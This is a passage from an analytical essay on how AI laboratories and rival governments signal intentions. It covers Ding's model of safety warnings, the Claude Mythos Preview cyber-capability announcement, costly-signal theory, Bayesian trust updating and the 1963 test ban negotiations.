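The reward rises by half, but the chance of ending in pursuit more than doubles. An official who checked only the accuracy of the warnings and how advanced their senders were would see no change.

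B doesn't have to choose at random. If possible rivals differ in how expensive it is for them to speed up, those with low costs pursue and the rest don't. The rival's belief then rises with the reward, but by less than it would if pursuit stayed constant.

B does not pursue if q is no higher than u, meaning that the danger deters B more than A's likely progress tempts it. In the example, a rule forcing laboratories to publish every dangerous finding would have the opposite effect. Advanced laboratories could no longer withhold these findings, so a report would leave B's belief at 0.6 and B would always pursue, but defenders would also hear of every danger.

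This assumes that B can still catch up. If A's lead were insurmountable, news of its progress would discourage B from investing, giving advanced laboratories another reason to disclose it. Ding's result therefore applies to close races, in which a few months' head start is valuable but not decisive.

### Accident risk, subsidies and confidential reports

Suppose the defenders' response to a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4. When b is 1.4, a warning lowers the risk by 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 point on average. When b is 2.1, the two effects cancel, and above that, warnings raise the risk on average.

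A laboratory whose only motive is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too will issue a warning only if this lowers the risk enough to justify the expense and any competitive loss. Ding concludes that voluntary warnings without outside rewards make accidents less likely, even when they provoke rivals. This may not hold if publicity, legal protection or a subsidy gives the laboratory another reason to warn. It may also fail if the harm falls unevenly, for example if a warning protects the laboratory's own customers while the rival's haste endangers everyone else.

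A subsidy can still be useful, because a laboratory ignores part of the harm an accident would do to others and therefore warns too rarely. In the example, accident risk is lowest when b is 1.05, half the break-even value, and 37.5% of warnings trigger pursuit. If a laboratory has enough of its own at stake, however, any subsidy raises the risk.

Letting laboratories choose between public warnings and confidential reports to defenders works better. Suppose the reward b is 2.1 for a public warning and 1.9 for a confidential report, which reaches fewer defenders. The chance of pursuit after a public warning drops from 0.75 to 0.10, which is the 0.2 difference in reward divided by K_H. If the chance were higher, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and B would have no reason to pursue the less advanced ones that still warned in public. The share of advanced laboratories that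 report at all rises from 12% to 38%, and the share of others from 27% to 40%. B's belief after a public warning remains 0.4. Raising a subsidy that pays equally for both kinds of report no longer makes pursuit more likely.

In Ding's numerical example, adding the confidential option makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. Replacing public warnings entirely with a confidential channel that never leaks prevents pursuit, but if the channel reaches too few defenders, public warnings can be safer despite the racing they cause.

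### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

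Anthropic addressed several audiences in its announcement. For defenders, it described flaws that developers had already fixed and published cryptographic hashes of others (codes that let it prove later what it had found without revealing the flaws now). Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave researchers and security practitioners more technical detail in a separate post. For customers, Anthropic listed prices and reported the highest scores yet on various coding tasks. It told American officials that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead in AI technology", and a paragraph later invited other AI companies to help set standards for the industry, which made the announcement a mixed signal as well as a warning.

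Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities posed a real danger. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier leading models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure how well AI can exploit flaws. It was less clear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws, because Anthropic's partners were spending far more than usual on looking for them.

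A competitor could easily infer from the model's dangerous hacking skills that Anthropic had made general progress. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, those skills came from general improvements, not from special training in hacking. Rivals also seemed able to challenge Anthropic's lead. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was two to three months ahead of the same trend.

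Ding recounts that Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in the 21 April interview for Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). The remark doesn't show that the danger was false, and the later tests are evidence that it was real. But if the charge is right, publicity was one of Anthropic's rewards for speaking, so its willingness to warn no longer guarantees that the warning made an accident less likely.

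The same dispute surrounds AI companies' wider warnings and their calls to slow down. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that talk of extinction can advertise the technology's power. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts without ties to large companies are just as worried. That is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but a sincere warning can also attract customers, so publicity may still influence what a company announces and when.

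It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's next moves were a response to Anthropic's announcement. A week after it, OpenAI opened a programme for security specialists to thousands more people and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The programme had begun on 5 February, two months before the warning, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), although the timing of the expansion suggests a reply. Giving defenders wider access also isn't pursuit in Ding's sense, which means a faster push for new capabilities. The release of GPT-5.5 fits that definition better. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) places it about two weeks before 7 May, but the date alone can't show whether OpenAI had already planned the release before the warning.

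To establish pursuit, researchers would need OpenAI's training and release schedules from before it learned of the model. They would also have to distinguish between what OpenAI inferred from the danger and what Anthropic told everyone by publishing test scores. Even 7 April may be too late a starting point, because an anonymous slide deck, *Anthropic Myth(OS)* (2026), dates a leak about the model to 26 March. Anthropic's group of defenders also included Google, a rival that builds competing models, so even a report to that group alone would not have been confidential in the sense that Ding's model requires.

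The evidence that OpenAI reacts quickly to news of progress is clearer. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, had been solved. On 1 September the company began using a new internal model to work on the remaining problems, and a week later it announced a solution to one. But the rumours included no proof of danger that might have made OpenAI hesitate, so the episode supports only the part of Ding's argument about progress tempting a rival to speed up.

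## How a rival weighs friendly words against hostile acts

A government that praises its rival and restricts the rival's chip supply in the same week has given conflicting evidence about its intentions. A hostile government could have offered the same praise and a merely nervous one could have imposed the same restriction, so how much each signal should count depends on how likely each kind of government was to send it. A signal that requires a sacrifice is better evidence if one kind of government is more willing to make that sacrifice than the other.

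### Four kinds of costly signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways in which leaders can gain credibility. They can sink costs by spending something at once, for example to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that requires no immediate spending but will hurt them later if they don't follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

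Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that costly signals differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the sender's later conduct affects it. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of signal.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Building a large public facility for testing AI systems |
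| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Promising voters that outside experts will test every model before release |
| Instalment | Later | None | Paying for years of checks on how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible | Now | The sender recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Housing AI chips in a foreign country that can seize them if the owner breaks its promise |

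The chip arrangement comes from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). The other examples adapt suggestions in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), an early attempt by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to apply the four kinds to AI.

A single act often combines several kinds of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, because the state pays for the mobilisation whatever happens and becomes more likely to win a war. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. A testing facility has a different weakness as a signal. A government bent on winning a race might build one anyway, because developers need reliable systems to win as well as to avoid accidents. Patell and Guest make this point about research into keeping AI systems within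 their written rules, which has limited value as a signal if developers would do it regardless.

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

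| Kind of cost | Average rating, no cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made a threat more believable only when the side making it could recover the cost by following through. Other kinds of low cost worked no better than no cost, which fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. Even threats with high instalment costs had no clear advantage over free ones, perhaps because people give less weight to costs that come later.

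Reducible costs may also explain why some gestures work even though they look inexpensive. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. That preparation would hardly have helped the United States win a war, but it would have made a war less costly to fight. According to Quek, the report was among the key intelligence Khrushchev received just before he wrote to propose a settlement. He also learned that American forces had gone on high alert, so the separate effect of the hospital report is unknown.

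These results are an imperfect guide to reassurance because the participants judged a threat. The wording also mattered a great deal. Ratings of a costless threat ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending only on how Quek described the absence of a cost. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost for every kind of cost except reducible costs, so ranking the four kinds by their scores would be unsafe.

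### When voters punish a broken promise

Leaders usually tie their hands by risking audience costs, the penalties for breaking a public commitment. Audience costs suit threats well, since a president who vows to defend a territory and then abandons it looks weak. They can back a promise of restraint only if voters would punish a president who agreed to hold back and then raced. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain from it. But they also cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

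Audience costs can also commit a leader to racing. A president who has promised to win the AI race may lose support by slowing down, so Beijing has reason to weigh that promise against any deal the president later proposes. But the promise also makes a public offer to slow down more credible if voters would object to the offer.

Historians and political scientists disagree about how much audience costs have mattered. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoid tying their hands completely because a binding commitment could drag them into the wrong war. Reiter's main evidence comes from Cold War commitments to fight, but governments have a similar reason to avoid binding promises about AI. In the assurance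 game, the worst result is holding back while the rival races. A government that doesn't plan to cheat may still insist on an exit clause because it fears that result, so its rival shouldn't treat the clause as proof of hostility.

### How large a concession must be

Kydd's condition for reassurance is that trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A reassuring concession must therefore be large enough that a hostile state won't imitate it, yet small enough that a trustworthy state will risk making it.

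A concession can meet both conditions under the payoffs used earlier for the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments split their contest into two stages, with a share s of the total stakes in the first. Trustworthy governments hold back in the first stage, and hostile ones race. In the second stage, a trustworthy government holds back only if its rival did so in the first. Each government starts out 50% sure that the other is trustworthy.

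A trustworthy government that holds back at the start expects 2 from the opening stage, because it gets 4 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. It expects 3 from the closing stage, since it gets 4 with a trustworthy rival and 2 with a hostile one. If it raced at the start, it would expect 2.5 and then only 2, because it would have frightened off a trustworthy rival. It therefore makes the concession if

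2s + 3(1 − s) ≥ 2.5s + 2(1 − s),

which means that s can be at most 2/3.

A hostile government that pretends to be trustworthy expects 2 from the opening stage and 3.5 from the closing one, when it exploits the trust it has won. Racing openly reverses these figures, giving it 3.5 and then 2. The pretence doesn't pay if

3.5s + 2(1 − s) ≥ 2s + 3.5(1 − s),

which means that s must be at least 1/2.

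With initial trust at 50%, the opening stage therefore has to account for between half and two-thirds of the stakes. If it accounts for less, a hostile government will accept the small sacrifice for the chance to cheat later. If it accounts for more, a trustworthy government won't dare to go first. At initial trust t, the lower limit is 3t/(2 + 2t) and the upper limit is 2t/(2 − t). The limits meet when t is 2/7, or about 29%, and below that no concession satisfies both. That minimum is still well under the 2/3 confidence these governments would need to settle everything at once.

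Charles Osgood's Cold War proposal for graduated concessions raises the same question of how large a concession should be. In an AI race, governments may be unable to choose how much is at stake at each step. If most of the advantage comes from one late breakthrough, restraint before then risks little, so a hostile government can easily imitate it.

### Adding up mixed evidence

Real concessions rarely separate trustworthy rivals from hostile ones so cleanly. Bayes' rule shows how far a less decisive signal should change a rival's mind. Let t be the initial level of trust, a the chance that a trustworthy rival would do what the observer saw, and h the chance that an untrustworthy one would. Trust then becomes

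ta / [ta + (1 − t)h].

Suppose Washington starts with trust of 0.5 in Beijing and will hold back only if trust reaches the threshold of 2/3. For simplicity, assume that a trustworthy Beijing always holds back and an untrustworthy one never does. The percentages below are invented.

| What Beijing does | Chance if trustworthy | Chance if untrustworthy | Change in Washington's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
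| Speaks warmly | 90% | 80% | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| Makes a costly concession | 80% | 20% | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Follows the concession with a hostile act | 30% | 70% | 0.80 to 0.63 |
| Follows it with a hostile act under domestic pressure | 60% | 70% | 0.80 to 0.77 |

Friendly words barely raise Washington's trust, because nearly every kind of rival uses them. The concession raises trust well above the threshold, but one hostile act brings it back below, and Washington races. Adding the friendly words to the concession and the hostile act raises trust only to 0.66, still just below the threshold.

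Domestic pressure makes a hostile act weaker evidence of bad intent, because it would push even a trustworthy Beijing towards that act. If Washington's initial confidence that Beijing is trustworthy is 0.80, it can tolerate any act that a trustworthy rival is at least half as likely to commit as an untrustworthy one. So a good explanation for a hostile act can do more to preserve trust than another compliment. But a hostile government would offer the same excuse, so the explanation helps most when the rival can check it. In November 2026, for example, Beijing could read for itself about the pressure on the US Commerce Department over chip smuggling.

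A rival can learn more from the absence of friendly words than from their presence. In the example, only 10% of trustworthy rivals and 20% of untrustworthy ones fail to speak warmly, so silence cuts trust from 0.50 to 0.33. In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) treat routine friendliness as more reassuring than this example does. In their model, states can reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative outward narrative, because hiding hostile policies is costly. If they are right, a government that alternates between praise and threats gives up a way to build trust without making a separate concession.

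The percentages can also change as governments learn which gestures earn trust. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a developer could signal good intentions without doing what the signal implies, and how perverse incentives change the signal's meaning over time. If the share of untrustworthy rivals making the concession rose from 20% to 60%, the same concession would raise trust only to 0.57.

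Multiplying probabilities in this way assumes that each piece of evidence is independent. Ten compliments from one speechwriter don't amount to ten pieces of evidence, whereas similar messages from people who can't easily coordinate might count for more. CSET's 2023 brief found that sending several signals can have complementary or contradictory effects, and that compatible messages from public and private leaders can make AI commitments more credible. The brief drew on published research and three case studies and did not measure how rivals reacted. A rival may also refuse to treat a company's messages as independent of its government's. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao of how Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, in which the researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

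### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

Governments have to decide what counts as evidence before they can weigh it. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis separated signals, which a sender can use to tell the truth or lie, from indices, which observers believe a sender can't easily fake. Observers may disagree about which is which. Some American officials treat unrest inside a rival state as an index of coming aggression because they think leaders start foreign quarrels to distract their people, while officials who reject that theory see no warning in it.

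Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) argued that people tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. When a conciliatory treasury and a hawkish commerce department send mixed signals because each is pursuing its own policy, a foreign observer can easily conclude that one is there to disguise the other.

Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine what evidence observers used to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. It covers how the Carter administration and the second-term Reagan administration viewed the Soviet Union, and how Britain viewed Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations: observers might look at costly actions, such as foreign interventions and arms control treaties; they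 might track changes in military strength; or they might attend selectively, with leaders trusting vivid personal impressions and intelligence agencies relying on the weapons data they know best.

The evidence strongly supported selective attention but was mixed for the other two explanations. Leaders gave face-to-face meetings particular weight. They also often ignored their own experts' evaluations, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo. A mixed signal can therefore divide the government that receives it. After a friendly summit and a rise in the rival's computing power, the president may feel reassured while the intelligence agencies grow more alarmed.

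The same division could affect a verification agreement. An observer who judges a rival by its costly actions may gain confidence when the rival signs, but one who judges by capabilities will wait until the rival has fewer weapons or, for AI, is using less computing power. Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether the observers were right about their adversaries. The observers all served Western democracies, so the study is only indirect evidence about how officials in Beijing interpret Washington.

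Prior beliefs affect how people interpret even costly concessions. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments that tested signals of reassurance on the American public. Those who had needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their beliefs. The same costly signal therefore pushed opinions further apart, since doves took it as good news and hawks remained sceptical.

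Such a split can arise even when both sides apply Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose a dove and a hawk both start with trust of 0.5 and both think that 80% of trustworthy rivals would make a certain concession. The dove thinks that 20% of untrustworthy rivals would make it too, so the dove's trust rises to 0.80. The hawk, who suspects a trick, puts that share at 60%, so the hawk's trust rises only to 0.57. Only the dove now favours holding back. A second, similar concession would raise the hawk's trust to 0.64, still below the threshold. A government trying to persuade hawks might therefore do better with an act that they agree is hard to fake.

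Committees can be harder to persuade than individuals. In a large experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, groups initially estimated an adversary's resolve to be higher than individuals did, then revised their estimates less after receiving new information. In a small group, an early hostile act may outweigh a later concession, even though the order of the evidence makes no difference under Bayes' rule. The experiment measured beliefs about resolve, though, and a group might treat evidence of goodwill differently.

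### How one misreading spreads

Mistakes matter more when each side responds to what it thinks the other has just done. Suppose two governments play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both follow tit-for-tat, holding back in the first round and then copying the rival's last move.

Without errors, Washington and Beijing cooperate for good. But suppose Beijing mistakes a routine rule for a breach and races for one round. Washington retaliates in the next round, while Beijing, having seen Washington hold back, returns to restraint. Beijing then retaliates in turn, and the two take turns racing until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or set both racing at once.

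If each government has a 1% chance of error in every round, each holds back only about 75% of the time after 34 rounds. In the long run this falls to 50%, and the average payoff drops from 3 to 2.25. Rarer errors slow the decline, but the long-run figure is still 50% for any small error rate above zero.

Governments can limit the damage by forgiving some of the rival's apparent defections. If both ignore a third of them, they hold back 97% of the time at the same error rate, and the average payoff recovers to 2.97. Forgiving more than a third would reward occasional deliberate defection. A government that races once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it then returns to restraint, it faces a 2/3 chance of retaliation, which would lower its next payoff by 3, so its expected loss is also 2. With more forgiveness, the expected loss would be smaller than the gain.

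How forgiving a government is also affects what it can learn about a rival's intentions. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which strict reciprocity gives hostile states a strong incentive to behave well. This produces more cooperation in the short term, but it makes good behaviour weaker evidence of good intentions. Under a more forgiving policy, hostile states cooperate less, so a rival's cooperation reveals more about its intentions. A government facing a decisive contest later may care more about learning whether its rival is hostile than about how the rival behaves now.

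### Why advanced AI strains reassurance

Forgiveness and retaliation both require another round. Patell and Guest consider a scenario in which there might not be one, where the United States develops powerful AI well before anyone else and gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can secure the outcomes it wants indefinitely. A rival that feared for its survival might attack first, the danger Katzke and Futerman described. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could bring such an advantage, but a rival may act on the fear anyway. They ask how the United States could show that it wouldn't "trample" its adversaries, their term for using the advantage to threaten another country's existence.

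Part of the difficulty is the power shift problem. Other countries can still constrain the United States, so today's evidence may not show how it would behave if it were far stronger. A sum that would hurt a country to pay now might also be trivial once AI had made it much richer.

The type shift problem is that a rival's intentions may change, because new leaders take office or existing ones develop new ambitions as domination becomes possible. Kydd's model and the Bayes example both treat a rival's type as fixed. Suppose instead that Beijing's trust in the present American government is 0.80, but it sees a 25% chance that a trustworthy government will turn hostile before it gains the advantage. Its trust in the future government is then only 0.60, below the threshold, even though its view of the present one hasn't changed. Regular diplomacy can help by supplying fresh evidence, but it can't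 show how a government will behave once it is dominant.

Sunk and instalment costs don't solve either problem. An aggressive United States would accept any cost that a restrained one would accept to avoid an attack, because it has even more to gain from surviving until it can dominate. A rival therefore can't tell from these costs which kind of government it faces.

Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination. Both kinds of government would then make the promise and keep it. The rival wouldn't know which kind it faced, but it wouldn't need to, because neither would gain by dominating it. A hostile speech should therefore do little damage. But a large enough penalty is hard to find. Lost reputation probably isn't one, because a dominant country would need other countries' goodwill less.

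If the United States housed chips abroad, it could face a material penalty for breaking its word. It could keep using the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them in response to a breach. Patell and Guest acknowledge that nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and that an aggressive United States might take them back by force. They regard the idea as speculative and far outside current national security policy.

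Even an act of restraint can alarm a rival. If the Pentagon promised to use secret AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression, or rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, either step might reassure Beijing about American intentions but also suggest that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest warn that this could speed up the competition. Similarly, in Ding's model of safety warnings, a laboratory that reports a danger also reveals its progress.

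Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. It may doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that Washington would use it to trample anyone. If attacking would be a fifth as bad for the rival as being trampled, it would attack only when it put the chance of being trampled above 20%. If it were sure that the United States would gain the advantage, Washington would have to persuade it that the chance of aggressive intentions was below 20%. But if it saw a 50% chance that such an advantage was possible and, in that case, an 80% chance that the United States would get it, Washington would only have to persuade it that the chance of aggressive intentions was below 50%. A promise may also need to last only a few years if the rival expects to catch up.

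Uncertainty could become less helpful as AI improves. Each advance may convince the rival that a decisive advantage is more likely, so a promise that was enough one year could be too weak the next.

Preventing an attack is also easier than preventing a race, because speeding up an AI programme would harm the rival far less than starting a war. Patell and Guest note that fear of American dominance might lead other governments to develop AI recklessly to keep pace. If racing did the rival only a fiftieth as much harm as being trampled, and would remove that danger, any chance of being trampled above 2% would justify racing. Given the same doubts about the technology, Washington would have to bring the perceived chance of aggressive intentions below 5% to prevent a race, compared with 50% to prevent an attack. Beijing might therefore cut safety tests even if a mixed signal had reassured it enough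 not to attack.

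## What Cold War détente shows

Détente is a deliberate easing of tension between rivals who remain rivals, so it almost always produces mixed signals. In 1963, from 1972 to 1980 and from 1983 to 1987, American and Soviet leaders negotiated nuclear treaties while denouncing each other. For each period, we can compare what the leaders said, what they did, what each side could check and what happened to weapons afterwards.

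### 1963: Osgood's plan and Kennedy's speech

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reverse an arms race, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. As Bunn (2023) explains in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, one side takes a friendly step that is large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger its own security. It announces a new, peaceful policy and invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. If the rival does, the next step is larger. If the rival does nothing, the first side keeps taking small steps, and if the rival does something hostile, the first side gives a measured response and carries on. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted Osgood's rules.

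Osgood's first steps are much smaller than the concessions that reassure in Kydd's model, where a hostile government will readily imitate a small sacrifice. Osgood relies on repeated steps to build trust. Suppose a rival starts with trust of 0.5, needs trust of 2/3 to hold back, and thinks an untrustworthy government would be 80% as likely as a trustworthy one to take each step. Three steps raise its trust to 0.66, just short of what it needs, and a fourth raises it to 0.71. But this calculation treats each step as separate evidence, and a government carrying out a planned deception would take all four. Bidgood, who favours GRIT, notes a similar objection from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, who argues that nothing in the method ensures that a partner who behaved well when little was at stake will do so when the temptation is greater.

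President John F. Kennedy seemed to try the idea on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In the *American University Commencement Address* (1963), he asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and recalled its enormous losses in the Second World War. He promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In the same speech, he called communism "profoundly repugnant" and blamed the Communist drive to impose its system on others for most of the world's tension.

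Kennedy gave up little at first by making the promise. The United States had last tested in the atmosphere in November 1962, and he could still test underground. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a longer halt as a sacrifice. They had argued in April that only testing "in all environments" could keep America superior in nuclear technology, so Kennedy was risking a fight with people whose support he needed in the Senate.

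Moscow reacted warmly. Murrow's *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency* (1963) told Kennedy that the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* had printed the speech in full. According to Bunn, *Pravda* printed it too, and the Soviets stopped jamming American radio so that their citizens could hear it. Five days after the speech, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. On 20 June the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which created the emergency hotline between Washington and Moscow.

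Some of this was under way before Kennedy spoke. In his speech, he mentioned the hotline as an existing proposal and announced that Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed to test ban talks in Moscow. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, credit both the speech and secret letters between the three leaders with breaking the deadlock. Bunn notes that Kennedy's team had also consulted the Soviets informally beforehand. The speech may have helped, but less than the sequence of events suggests.

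### The hostile speech in Berlin

Sixteen days after the peace speech, Kennedy mocked those who thought the West could work with the Communists, telling a huge crowd in West Berlin, "Let them come to Berlin." American Heritage's *Ich bin ein Berliner* recounts that he had planned a conciliatory speech but improvised after seeing the Berlin Wall. He exclaimed "Oh, Christ" when he realised what he had done. Later that day, he told a university audience that he did believe in the great powers working together.

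Khrushchev could easily have used the second speech as a reason to break off the talks. Instead, six days after it, he called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He had rejected a similar British and American offer the year before. On 26 July, the day after negotiators initialled the treaty, he told the American envoy Averell Harriman that the 10 June speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt (U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*). He had just got his treaty, so his praise is weak evidence of what moved him, but he plainly hadn't let the second speech cancel the first.

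There are good reasons why he might not have. West Berliners feared that Washington would trade away their security for a deal with Moscow, so almost any American president would have spoken firmly there. The speech was therefore poor evidence of Kennedy's intentions on testing. Khrushchev could also judge the offer by its terms, which didn't depend on Kennedy's opinion of communism.

### Why the test ban needed no inspectors

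For eight years, underground tests had been the main obstacle to a nuclear test ban. According to LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a declassified US government history, the United States argued that seismic signals alone couldn't distinguish a significant number of underground explosions from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. The Soviet Union replied that each country's own instruments were enough.

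The two sides came to argue over the number of inspections. In the early 1960s American officials usually asked for 20 a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors. If the Soviet Union secretly tested five times in a year, and inspectors chose tremors at random and recognised every test site they visited, 20 inspections would have a 68% chance of catching at least one test. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, Washington eventually offered to accept seven inspections, which would have a 31% chance. Moscow would allow no more than three, which would have a 14% chance.

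The American figures rested partly on a mistake. After underground tests in 1958, a US Air Force office reported that small earthquakes were more common than experts had thought and would be harder to tell from explosions. Burr and Montford found that the office had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The Soviets correctly challenged the numbers, but the work was so secret that the error became known only years later. If there were only 50 unidentified tremors a year, Moscow's three inspections would have had a 28% chance of detecting a violation, nearly as high as Washington expected from seven.

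Secretary of State John Foster Dulles predicted that the Soviets would see the revised figures as a "breach of faith", and the Soviets did treat the figures as a diversion. An honest change in technical advice during a negotiation can look exactly like an excuse to avoid an agreement.

Soviet secrecy was just as hard to interpret. Many Americans saw the refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of a plan to cheat. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the inspectors would be spies, and later wrote that they would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position". A government can therefore refuse inspections because it fears its rival, without intending to break the deal.

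The negotiators solved the problem by leaving out underground tests. In the other three environments, both sides thought their existing equipment could detect violations from a distance. Once they set the disputed part aside, they finished a treaty in Moscow in only ten days.

An earlier attempt had relied on promises. From November 1958 the three powers stopped testing while they negotiated, after each had hurried through some final tests in September and October. They had no binding treaty and no agreed system for checking one another. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though he promised notice before any test. The pause continued until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The pause lasted almost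 three years, which is a respectable result for unverified promises, but the rush of tests before it and the burst afterwards undid part of the benefit.

### What the 1963 treaty changed

The Limited Test Ban Treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, and so ended most of the radioactive fallout. It did much less to slow the arms race. The Joint Chiefs supported it only after the White House accepted their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring, and underground tests became routine. But the historian Richard Rhodes, cited by the Nuclear Museum, thought the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, because underground tests were much more expensive.

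Each side also took steps that the other could not fully verify. In the following months, according to Bunn, they announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and pulled some troops back from the front line in Central Europe. They consulted informally but did not negotiate the details. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "the Kennedy experiment" and read it as support for Osgood's approach. In his account, the gestures changed the psychological mood even though most had little strategic value. The experiment ended because of its own success. The Soviets began to offer initiatives of their own, West Germany objected, an election was approaching, and Washington feared losing control of the process. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) adds that Etzioni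 overlooked further initiatives under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson.

Kennedy was probably not following Osgood's plan. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. According to the Belfer Center article, Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, including a copy sent by a man in Michigan, but presidents receive many books they don't read. An unplanned success could still support Osgood's theory, but it makes the match between his plan and the events less impressive.

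Other explanations fit the same events. Thirty-four senators had proposed a resolution supporting a partial ban in late May, before Kennedy spoke (IAEA). An essay in The New York Review of Books argued that Khrushchev accepted the ban because of the same economic strain that had led him to put missiles in Cuba, which was cheaper than matching American forces. Both governments also hoped that a ban would make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons. Washington worried about a Chinese bomb and Moscow about a West German one, and Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China. Two rivals that both want to stop a third country can make a deal even if they trust each other very little.

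### 1972 to 1980: counting missiles from space

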